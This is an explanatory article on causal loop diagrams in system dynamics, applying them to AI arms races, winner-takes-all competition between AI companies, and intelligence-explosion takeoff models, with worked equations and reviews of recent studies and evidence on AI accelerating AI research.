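# Causal loop diagrams for AI races, takeoff and governance

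## How to draw and read a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram maps causes and effects. Its words name quantities that can rise or fall, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Each arrow has a sign, called its polarity, which is plus if more of the cause makes the effect higher than it would otherwise have been and minus if it makes the effect lower. People usually draw these diagrams to find feedback loops, which are closed circles of arrows through which a change in one quantity affects others and then returns to affect the first. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change and a balancing loop counteracts it. Many arguments about artificial intelligence describe such loops. For instance, more capable AI earns more money, which developers spend on chips to build still more capable AI.

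Causal loop diagrams are part of system dynamics, a way of simulating companies, cities and economies that the engineer Jay Forrester founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell every three years. Forrester traced the swings by hand calculation to the plants' own rules for hiring and layoffs. His *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) used diagrams of stocks and flows rather than causal loop diagrams. He drew stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, like water in a bathtub, as boxes, and flows, the rates that add to stocks or drain them, as pipes with valves.

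The simpler word-and-arrow form came later, and partly from outside the field. Maruyama's *The Second Cybernetics* (1963) included a signed diagram of a growing city, with arrows between population, migration, garbage, bacteria and disease. George Richardson, a system dynamicist who wrote a history of feedback thinking in 1991, counted it as the first formal use in print. Within system dynamics, simple causal loop diagrams appeared in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and Michael Goodman's study notes taught the conventions to students in the mid-1970s. So the form caught on about a decade after Forrester's book, at first to explain existing simulation models. Many people now draw the diagrams before building a model, or without building one. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) became a standard reference for the rules.

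### From a question to signed arrows

A course glossary from MIT OpenCourseWare lists five steps: choosing variables, linking them with arrows, giving each link a direction of effect, indicating delays, and working out the polarity of the whole loop. It helps to start with a question and finish by writing out the story. There is little experimental evidence for any of this. Lane (2008), in *The emergence and use of diagramming in system dynamics*, thought the diagrams had many benefits but called modellers' knowledge of those benefits "craft wisdom".

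The question should come with a rough graph of the behaviour over time that needs explaining, which system dynamicists call a reference mode. For example, if the question is why the number of AI chips in data centres might climb faster and faster for some years and then level off, the graph would show that curve. The graph helps set the model boundary, meaning the choice of which variables the diagram explains, which it takes as given and which it leaves out. A variable that doesn't help explain the climb or the levelling off can be left out.

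The next step is to name the variables. Each needs a name that makes sense with "more" or "less" in front of it, and preferably a unit. This example has five variables: installed chips (a number of chips), chip purchases (chips per year), revenue (dollars per year), electricity price (dollars per megawatt-hour) and AI capability (say, a score on some fixed set of tests). "Technology" would be a poor variable because nobody could say what one more unit of it was. "Rising revenue" would also be poor, because the diagram has to make sense when revenue falls too.

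Arrows stand for direct causes only. In this example, revenue and electricity prices will tend to rise together because installed chips push up both (revenue by way of capability). But a plus arrow from electricity price to revenue would imply that a government could raise AI companies' sales by taxing power. Sterman explains in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams* (The Systems Thinker) that correlations reflect how a system has behaved so far and may break down when someone tries a new policy, which is often when people want to use the diagram.

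The sign of a link shows whether an increase in the cause raises or lowers the effect, other things equal. Beginners tend to mark the link from electricity price to purchases as positive because purchases go up when electricity gets cheaper. Richardson, in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (1997), recommends taking each link separately and always starting from a rise in the variable at the tail of the arrow. A higher electricity price means fewer purchases, so the link is negative.

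| Cause | Effect | Sign | What an increase in the cause does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Revenue | + | Customers pay for more work |
| Revenue | Chip purchases | + | Developers can afford more chips each year |
| Chip purchases | Installed chips | + | More chips join the ones already running |
| Installed chips | AI capability | + | Developers train and run stronger models |
| Installed chips | Electricity price | + | Data centres compete for more power |
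| Electricity price | Chip purchases | − | A new chip costs more to run, so developers buy fewer |

The phrase "other things equal" matters just as much. In a boom year, electricity prices and chip purchases might both rise because revenue grew so much. The last link in the table is still negative, because with the same revenue and cheaper power, developers would have bought even more chips.

Sometimes neither sign seems right for an arrow. If an AI company raises its price per query, for example, its revenue could rise or fall. According to Sterman, an ambiguous sign usually means that one arrow combines two causal paths. Here, a higher price brings in more money per query (plus) but reduces the number of queries customers buy (minus), so the number of queries should be a separate variable.

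*Business Dynamics* gives the plus sign two mathematical definitions, one for ordinary links and one for flows into stocks. For an ordinary link from $X$ to $Y$, plus means that the partial derivative is positive:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X} > 0$$

That is, nudge $X$ up, hold every other cause of $Y$ fixed, and $Y$ goes up. Revenue to chip purchases is a link of this kind. Where $X$ is a flow into a stock $Y$, plus means that $X$ adds to $Y$:

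$$Y(t) = Y(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} \big(X(s) + \dots\big)\, ds$$

The link from chip purchases to installed chips is of this second kind. The number of chips running now depends on all purchases to date, minus the chips owners have retired, and not on the current rate of purchase. A link is negative if the derivative is below zero or the flow subtracts from the stock.

Anyone who has equations can work out the arrows' signs from them. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), a mathematical treatment of these diagrams, gives inflows a plus and outflows a minus and takes the remaining signs from the formulas. In a ratio of two positive quantities, the numerator gets a plus and the denominator a minus. For example, if chip purchases equaled a hardware budget divided by the price of a chip, the arrow from the budget would be positive and the arrow from the price negative.

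### Loops, delays and stocks

Following the arrows in the table until they return to their starting point gives two loops, with square brackets here standing in for a box:

- **R1:** AI capability →(+) revenue →(+) chip purchases →(+) [installed chips] →(+) AI capability
- **B1:** [installed chips] →(+) electricity price →(−) chip purchases →(+) [installed chips]

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. Zero counts as even, so R1 is reinforcing, while B1 has one minus and is balancing. Maruyama stated this rule in 1963, and it works because each minus reverses the direction of the change and two reversals cancel. Sterman prefers to trace a small change all the way around the loop, since it is easy to miscount signs or get one wrong. In B1, for example, extra chips raise the price of electricity, so developers buy fewer chips. The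 loop counteracts the original increase because installed chips end up lower than they would have been if the price had not moved.

Sterman also advises writing in the goal of each balancing loop, the state towards which it pushes the system. In B1 the goal is roughly the number of chips at which electricity is so expensive that one more chip wouldn't pay for itself. That number depends partly on how much revenue a chip earns, which depends on AI capability, so the ceiling on chips can move. This is easier to notice when the diagram includes the goal.

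A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. Modellers usually mark it with two short parallel lines across the arrow, normally without a number. In this example, the arrow from purchases to installed chips needs this mark because chips take time to arrive and data centres take time to build. According to the *Stocks and Flows* chapter of *Business Dynamics*, every delay contains a stock. The parallel lines stand for that stock when the modeller chooses not to draw it. Here it would be the chips that developers have bought but not yet switched on.

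Sterman suggests finding the stocks by imagining a snapshot of the system. The stocks are the things one could count or measure in it. A photograph of every data centre would show the installed chips, but not how many chips per year developers were buying. Units also distinguish stocks from flows, since a flow is always measured in the stock's units per period of time. A strict modeller might box more than one variable here, but installed chips is the obvious one. Sterman, for example, also treats prices as stocks, because a posted price stands until somebody changes it.

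The last step is to write out each loop as a story that someone could dispute, because weak links are easier to spot in a story than in a set of arrows. In R1, better AI wins paying customers, developers spend part of the income on chips, and the larger stock of chips lets them build better AI. In B1, each new data centre makes power scarcer and more expensive, until developers cut back their orders. A reader might object to B1 that large developers sign long-term power contracts or build their own plants, so the market price hardly affects them.

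### Why "moves in the same direction" is wrong

"Higher than it would otherwise have been" is clumsy, and many people use a shorter definition in which plus means that the two variables move in the same direction. By the 1990s it was common to label arrows S for "same" and O for "opposite" instead of plus and minus, a style that *The Systems Thinker* helped popularise. Richardson objected in the 1997 article that such labels are false for at least one arrow in almost every loop worth drawing, reviving an argument from a 1976 paper that *System Dynamics Review* published in 1986.

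Richardson illustrates the problem with an epidemic, but the chips show it too. Suppose there are 100 installed chips and none are retired. Developers buy 10 in the first year, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Purchases fall, but installed chips rise from 100 to 110, then 116, then 120. The two variables move in opposite directions, even though the arrow between them would be labeled S. The careful definition still holds, because 120 is fewer than the 130 chips there would have been if developers had kept buying 10 a year.

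The short definition still fails when retirements are included. If owners scrap 5 chips a year, the same purchases give a stock of 105, 106 and then 105 chips. The stock falls only once purchases drop below retirements, which happens after purchases have started to fall.

The problem is general because, as Richardson points out, every loop in a complete system dynamics model contains a stock with a flow into or out of it. R1 and B1, for example, both include the arrow from purchases to installed chips. The S and O labels cause no trouble in loops drawn without stocks, but Richardson thinks such loops describe at best loosely how a system changes.

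This matters because people don't handle stocks well by instinct. *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?* (Sterman, 2009) describes earlier findings that even highly educated adults often assume a system's output rises and falls with its input. Someone who assumes this could read about a drop in chip orders and conclude that the world's AI computing power was shrinking, and an S on the arrow would encourage that mistake.

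Richardson prefers to solve this by keeping the plus and minus signs on every link and drawing boxes round the obvious stocks. A plus arrow into a box then reads as "adds to" and a minus arrow as "subtracts from". On other arrows, the signs have their ordinary meaning, that the two variables change in the same or opposite direction. Drawing the stocks and flows in full, with pipes, also works. Richardson would even accept S and O on the ordinary links, as long as the arrows into stocks have plus and minus signs.

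Richardson conceded that the "than it would otherwise have been" wording is correct, but was less happy with it on its own because it hides the fact that one variable is a flow filling up another. That seems right as advice about teaching, but the wording is logically sufficient, and it is useful for checking any link when a diagram doesn't mark stocks with boxes, as is often the case. The looser definition is still in use. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, defines positive polarity as movement in the same direction. *The Young Adult Sleep model*, a recent mental-health study, uses that phrase but adds that the effect may only end up higher than it would have been without the change.

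### What simple loops tend to do

A reinforcing loop by itself tends to produce accelerating growth. If R1 adds 20% to the stock of chips every year, 100 chips become 120, then 144, then 173, and the number doubles in just under four years. Reinforcing loops can also drive a collapse, but R1 as drawn can't, because the diagram contains no retirements, so the stock never shrinks.

A balancing loop by itself tends to approach its goal. Suppose owners want 200 chips and close half of the remaining gap each year, buying chips when they have too few and switching some off when they have too many. If they start with 100, the stock grows to 150, 175 and then 187.5, by a smaller amount each year.

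With a delay, owners respond to last year's count. Under the same goal and rule, the stock then goes to 150, 200, 225, 225, 212.5, 200 and 194, overshooting 200 and swinging around it as it settles. If the owners try to close the whole gap each year with the same delay, the stock cycles between 100 and 300 forever. All of these cases have the same arrows and signs, because the signs don't determine the time lag or the size of the counteraction. Maruyama had already noted that a balancing loop may settle or oscillate depending on these two factors.

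Joining R1 to B1 makes the gap wider. Ford describes the usual route to S-shaped growth, the curve in the original question, as a shift in loop dominance (which loop governs the behaviour at a given time) from a reinforcing loop to a balancing one. Write $K$ for installed chips, $C$ for capability, $R$ for revenue, $E$ for electricity price and $P$ for purchases. With no retirements and no delays, $dK/dt = P$, and the effect of an extra chip on the growth of the stock is

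$$\frac{dP}{dK} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial R}\,\frac{dR}{dC}\,\frac{dC}{dK} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial E}\,\frac{dE}{dK}$$

The first term is R1, which the signs in the table make positive, and the second is B1, which they make negative. Each added chip speeds up purchases while R1 is the larger term and slows them down once B1 is larger. The sizes of the terms reflect loop gain, which is how strongly a change returns to its starting point after one trip round a loop. The plus and minus signs don't show these sizes. Predicting whether and when the curve bends requires estimates of the loop gains and usually a simulation model, which is a version of the diagram with an equation for every link.

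## Mapping an AI race between rivals

The chip example treated all AI developers as one group. In a race, each side also reacts to the other, so the diagram needs separate variables for each side. Suppose there are two rivals, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Each has a stock of AI strength, such as chips, military drones or the capability of its best model. Each also has a shortfall, which is how far its strength falls below the level it wants, given what the other side has.

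If B's strength stays fixed, A builds until its shortfall is gone, like the owners in the last section who wanted 200 chips. This is a balancing loop, and B has one too. But each side's strength sets the other's goal, so when A builds, B's shortfall grows and B builds, which makes A's shortfall grow again. The two balancing loops join into a larger reinforcing loop. Costs add another balancing loop on each side, because a bigger stock is more expensive to run and leaves less money for additions.

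- **A catches up:** [A's strength] →(−) A's shortfall →(+) A's building →(+) [A's strength]
- **B catches up:** [B's strength] →(−) B's shortfall →(+) B's building →(+) [B's strength]
- **Escalation:** [A's strength] →(+) B's shortfall →(+) B's building →(+) [B's strength] →(+) A's shortfall →(+) A's building →(+) [A's strength]
- **A's costs:** [A's strength] →(+) A's running costs →(−) A's building →(+) [A's strength]
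- **B's costs:** [B's strength] →(+) B's running costs →(−) B's building →(+) [B's strength]

System dynamicists call this arrangement the escalation archetype, and international relations scholars call it a security dilemma. It can arise even when neither side is aggressive.

The reinforcing loop doesn't guarantee a race. If both sides want only to match each other, the weaker one catches up and both stop building. For the race to continue, at least one side has to want a lead, and costs have to be low enough for building to continue. The plus and minus signs on the diagram's arrows don't show how big a lead either side wants or how strongly costs discourage building.

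### Richardson's equations

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson (not the George Richardson of the last section) wrote equations for this kind of race, which he set out in *Arms and Insecurity* (1949). If $x$ is A's level of arms and $y$ is B's, they are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

Olinick (2024) builds up the arms race equations one term at a time. The terms $ky$ and $lx$ represent fear, since each side arms in proportion to what the other has. The terms $-ax$ and $-by$ represent internal limits on further arming, which *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* calls "fatigue and expense". The constants $g$ and $h$ represent ill will, or goodwill if negative, that doesn't depend on either side's arms.

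The race settles if $ab$ is greater than $kl$. If $kl$ is greater and both sides bear ill will, the race escalates without limit. If B adds one unit of arms and keeps it, A's arms settle $k/a$ units higher. B then responds with $l/b$ units for each unit A added. One trip round the escalation loop therefore multiplies the original change by $kl/ab$, the loop gain. When this gain is below one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last.

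For example, if $a$, $b$, $g$ and $h$ are all 1 and both sides start at zero, they stay equal. The table shows each side's arms in this case.

| Time | $k = l = 0.5$ | $k = l = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

The race settles at 2 with the weaker reactions but reaches about 32 at time 10 and keeps growing with the stronger ones, even though every arrow and sign is the same.

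Ordinary behaviour can produce these numbers. Suppose each side closes its shortfall at a rate of 50% a year, and costs wear down its stock at another 50% a year, so $a = 1$. Then $k$ is 0.5 if each side wants to match the other, and 1.2 if each wants 2.4 times what the other has. Greater ambition alone can therefore keep a race from settling.

Whether the race settles depends only on the product of $k$ and $l$, so a weak reaction from one rival can offset a strong reaction from the other. With $k = 2$ and $l = 0.4$, A reacts very strongly to B, but the race still settles, at 15 for A and 7 for B.

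Finding the right numbers for a real race is harder. Smith points out in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that Richardson never specified exactly what the variables referred to. This let people apply the model to many situations, but nobody could estimate or test it without adding their own interpretation. An AI race has the same problem, since $x$ could be spending, chips or test scores, and $k$ might be different for each.

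### A simulated race for autonomous weapons

In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) turned a race diagram into a simulation. Working at TNO, a Dutch research institute, they started from Jay Forrester's 1984 system dynamics version of Richardson's equations. They modeled two imaginary nations, a leader and a challenger. The leader has a bigger economy and more and better autonomous weapons, while the challenger's economy generally grows faster. The leader also has stricter ethical standards, so in the model it needs more people to operate each system and trains them for longer.

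The model drew on interviews with defence modellers, strategic analysts, academics, entrepreneurs and members of the Dutch army's robotics unit, all based in the Netherlands. The resulting diagram was an extended version of the escalation archetype. In *Modelling a Race for Autonomy*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Wilmes (2023) concluded from the diagram that a build-up by one nation would "almost always" escalate into an arms race.

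In the simulation, each nation estimates how many autonomous systems its rival has and decides how many it wants, depending partly on whose systems are better. Nobody knows the right values for most of the quantities, so Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with a different combination of values each time. For instance, the leader began with 1,000 to 5,000 systems and the challenger with 100 to 1,500, and each could misjudge the other's stock by up to 25%. Each run covered 30 years and counted as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years.

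Races occurred in about 40% of runs, although the paper's abstract says that "most" runs lead to races. Races were more common when both nations were quick to revise how much superiority they wanted. This fits the equations, where faster reactions mean a larger $k$ and $l$.

The researchers then tried two policies. In one, both nations agreed to cap the autonomy of their weapons, so that a machine needed human approval to act on its own suggestions. In the other, the leader hindered the challenger by cutting off its funding, skilled staff and components. The winner was the nation with the more effective fleet after 30 years, measured as the number of systems times their average effectiveness.

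| Policy | Runs with a race | Races the leader won | Other runs the leader won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Agreed cap on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| Leader hinders challenger | 10% | 87% | 85% |

The cap made races rarer, but the leader won only 12% of them instead of 26%. This is because a nation with much better weapons doesn't feel it has to match its rival's numbers. When the cap stops the nations from competing on quality, they compete on quantity instead. The leader is worse at this because each extra system requires more staff and training.

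Across all runs, however, the figures in the table imply that the leader's share of wins fell only from about 40% to 38% under the cap. The overall drop was small because the cap made races less common, and the leader still won about half of the runs without a race.

Hindering the challenger looks far better for the leader, but the model assumes that it always works and costs nothing. When the challenger could retaliate in the same way, the model produced no races. That result deserves little weight because the model leaves out any wider damage from two powers sabotaging each other.

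These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions that the researchers sampled, not probabilities, and Wilmes and van Waas note that some runs are more likely than others. In about two thirds of the races, according to the thesis, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its GDP on defence, a level Wilmes considers extreme. Dropping those runs would bring the share of races below 20%.

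The simulation has no diplomacy, and Wilmes removed trade from an early version of the diagram, although trade could either slow a race or speed it up. The model therefore can't show whether diplomacy or trade would end a race between two nations. The explanation of the cap seems more useful than the percentages, because a reader can check each step and ask whether real militaries would behave that way.

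### Will one AI company win?

McCreary's *Winner Takes All?* (2026) uses a causal loop diagram to examine whether one AI company will pull away from the rest. It describes nine loops and draws all but one, a balancing loop in which the market splits between specialised products. McCreary rated the strength of each drawn loop as of May 2026.

| Loop | Type | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
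| Self-improvement | Reinforcing | Better models write better code, so engineers build the next model faster | Strong |
| Autonomous research | Reinforcing | Models run their own experiments without waiting for people | Emerging |
| Capital | Reinforcing | Better models attract money, which buys computing power | Strong, uneven |
| Data | Reinforcing | Customers' use of a model produces private training data | Strong, accelerating |
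| Computing limits | Balancing | Stronger models need more scarce chips and power | Very strong |
| Evaluation | Balancing | Stronger models are harder to test, which slows progress | Very strong |
| Diffusion | Balancing | Rivals copy the leader | Weakening |
| Price | Balancing | Customers choose cheaper models, so the leader gets less data | Strong |

McCreary concludes that if the autonomous research loop makes AI research self-sustaining inside one company, that company wins, and that otherwise several companies keep competing.

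The diagram doesn't establish this. The conclusion requires the autonomous research loop to overpower all the balancing loops, which depends on their gains. But the ratings are adjectives with no measurements or equations behind them, and the accompanying page, *Winner-Takes-All CLD*, lets readers drag the variables around but doesn't calculate anything. The arrows also don't show whether the evaluation loop would be enough to stop the research loop. McCreary says it would not, but also argues in the same article that "you cannot self-improve faster than you can self-evaluate", which suggests that it might.

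The four reinforcing loops also don't explain why one AI company would win, because every company could have all of them. If two companies both double their capability each year, the leader's relative lead stays the same. For one company to win, its loops have to be stronger than its rivals', or it has to take money, customers or staff from them. McCreary argues this for capital, since big investments help some companies more than others, but a diagram of whether one company would win needs separate stocks for the leader and its rivals, like the one at the start of this section.

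McCreary suggests measuring, for example, whether a company improves its training methods faster than its human researchers plausibly could, and whether the leader keeps its advantage in computing power through a market downturn. Measurements like these could be a first step toward estimating how strong the loops are.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the think tank RAND, put equations behind a similar set of loops. It concerns two economic blocs rather than companies, and asks when an early lead in AI fades and when it grows until the follower can't catch up. In the simplest version, chips are plentiful and investment responds quickly. Write $T$ for the leader's lead in technology and $D$ for its lead in deployment, meaning how widely the economy uses AI. Once the initial head start is over,

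$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \lambda_T T + \beta D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} = \rho T + \lambda_D D$$

$\beta$ measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and $\rho$ measures how strongly better technology widens use. The two $\lambda$s are negative if each lead tends to fade by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. In that case, the lead keeps growing if $\beta\rho > \lambda_T\lambda_D$. This condition has the same form as Richardson's $kl > ab$, but the reinforcing loop runs between two kinds of lead instead of two rivals' arms.

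Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases again have identical signs, but the sizes of the coefficients produce different outcomes. The lead fades when both $\lambda$s are −0.25, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\rho$ is 0.1, but it keeps growing when both $\lambda$s are −0.2 and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are 0.9.

Sytsma also simulated thousands of combinations of values, with chip shortages and slow investment included. The lead eventually faded in only about 20% of runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. About 96% of the runs that reached this gap had a positive $\lambda_T$, meaning that better AI helped the leader build still better AI.

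This result follows largely from the range of values Sytsma chose, so it supports McCreary less than it first appears to. The simulations drew $\lambda_T$ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a positive value. Since $\lambda_D$ was always negative, any positive $\lambda_T$ satisfied the runaway condition. Lowering the upper limit would have produced fewer runaway leads, and the limit of 0.50 rests on rough assumptions about how much of a research speed-up a leader could keep to itself. Sytsma says the results are not a forecast.

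The remaining 4% of extreme runs are evidence against McCreary's conclusion. In nearly all of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used the hardware to deploy more AI, and so earned more. A loop like McCreary's capital loop, if strong enough, can therefore produce a runaway lead without self-improving AI.

How well intervention works also depends on which loop is causing the gap. Sytsma tested a case in which the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own, using strong measures to slow the leader's technology and restrict its hardware. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it.

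### Testing a single arrow

Sytsma let both $\beta$ and $\rho$ range from zero to one because there was no evidence to narrow them down. Researchers could make progress by testing links one at a time. A common link in race diagrams is a plus arrow from a side's shortfall to its unsafe development, on the theory that whoever is behind will cut corners.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested for this effect in an online game. Two players acted as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, compared with the 0.6 to 2.4 units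 on offer in each round. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

The analysis covers 338 players and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time in each of the other two versions. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

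The clearest pattern, found in a later exploratory analysis, was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development roughly doubled if their rival had chosen it in the previous round. That would justify plus arrows in both directions between A's and B's unsafe development, which form a reinforcing loop.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In one statistical model, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a similar model that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). In simpler models, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Even in the model with the strongest result, the estimated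 effect changes direction for players whose own last choice was unsafe, so a single plus or minus sign can't represent the link.

Part of the difficulty is that unsafe choices also help players get ahead. A player who likes taking risks will tend to lead and to keep taking risks, which can hide any effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han similarly warn against reading their results as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before. The researchers set the maximum risk in each version of the game, but the players' own choices determined their positions. A direct test of the arrow would be to give some players a head start at random and see whether their rivals took more risks.

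## Mapping AI takeoff and the government response

In Sytsma's simulations, most runaway leads involved AI that helped its developer build better AI. The same loop is central to arguments about AI takeoff, a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide it into three reinforcing loops:

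- **Software:** [AI capability] →(+) software research →(+) software improvements →(+) [AI capability]
- **Chip technology:** [AI capability] →(+) chip research →(+) chip quality →(+) computing power →(+) [AI capability]
- **Chip production:** [AI capability] →(+) work by robots →(+) [chip factories] →(+) computing power →(+) [AI capability]

Software here includes training methods and data as well as code. The loops have very different delays, because training a leading model takes about three months while building a chip factory takes years. The table also gives the researchers' rough odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and how far it could multiply effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

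| Loop | Main delay | Odds of sustaining acceleration | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 1 million times |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 100,000 times, without using energy from space |

These odds assume that nothing like regulation or war interferes. The slowest loop is the most likely to sustain acceleration, so a strong loop is not necessarily a fast one. If each cycle doubled AI capability, a three-month loop would multiply it by 16 in a year, while a three-year loop would need three years to double it.

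### One loop, several growth paths

In this debate, progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the 20% annual growth in chips from the first section would not count. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains that a reinforcing loop can produce steady exponential growth without acceleration in this sense.

An equation from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the difference clear. If $S$ is the level of AI software and $\beta$ measures diminishing returns,

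$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta}$$

The right-hand side can be read as $S \times S^{-\beta}$. The first factor is the amount of research, which grows with $S$ because AI does the work. The second is how much progress each unit of research brings. If $\beta$ is positive, discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The table starts from $S = 1$ and gives, for each $\beta$, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

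| $\beta$ | Software doublings per doubling of research | $S$ at time 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 36 |
| 0 | 1 | About 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 2 | Already infinite at time 2 |

More software means faster progress in all three rows, so the arrow has a plus sign in each. The last row describes growth so fast that something outside the equation, such as a physical limit, would have to stop it, because no real technology becomes infinite.

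Current estimates are too uncertain to show which row is closest to the truth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2 software doublings per doubling of research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the equation, software reaches infinity at time 6 if the value is 1.2, and before time 1.5 if it is 3.6. If the value is 0.4, software reaches only about 6 by time 10.

At the bottom of that range even the sign changes. Below 0.5 doublings, discoveries get harder so quickly that each improvement in software slows the next one. This is the situation Sterman warned about, in which one arrow combines two causal paths. A better diagram would add a second loop:

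- **Diminishing returns:** [AI capability] →(+) difficulty of further gains →(−) software improvements →(+) [AI capability]

Many takeoff diagrams would be more informative with this balancing loop.

### When growth becomes explosive

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extend the analysis to an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A simplified version of the condition is

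$$f_S r_S + f_H r_H + e > 1$$

Here $f_S$ is the share of software research that AI has automated, and $r_S$ is the number of software doublings per doubling of research. $f_H$ and $r_H$ are the corresponding quantities for hardware, and $e$ is the contribution of other sectors and the economic loop. The terms add because better software and better hardware both supply more AI labour to every sector. Within a single loop, the strengths of the links multiply, as in the two-rival equations.

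By the paper's estimates, automating 20% of hardware research would be enough by itself, as would automating 13% of the work in every sector. Fully automating software research alone would be right at the threshold.

In the simplified condition, these thresholds imply that $r_H$ is about 5 and $r_S$ about 1. The hardware figure agrees with the historical record cited by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in which doubling research inputs produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Surprisingly, a small amount of automation in hardware could matter as much as complete automation in software.

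Because software is close to the threshold for explosive growth, small changes in the estimates matter. Full automation of software research would be explosive on its own if $r_S$ were 1.2, but not if it were 0.9. A little automation in other sectors can also make growth explosive. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

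### How strong is the loop in practice?

One objection is that AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this and the months needed to train each new model as the two main obstacles. It responds that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training, and could continue to do so. That would weaken the obstacles, but how much depends on whether clever ideas can replace large experiments, which nobody has measured well.

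Researchers can also hinder each other's work. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible for enormous numbers of AI researchers, because people can divide a project into only so many useful parts. According to the paper, automation will probably still produce a technological explosion, but perhaps later.

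The data on research returns are weak too. Forethought had to use the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. For language models, it relied on an estimate that training efficiency doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That estimate measures how little computing power developers need to reproduce an old ability, but Forethought thinks new abilities may have mattered more.

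More direct evidence came in late 2026. A team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

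The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier the same month, mainly because of an estimate that AI was speeding up one lab's research.

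Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI is doing more of the research while the research gets harder. In that case, the reinforcing loop and the diminishing returns loop would both be strong, and the pace of progress would hardly change.

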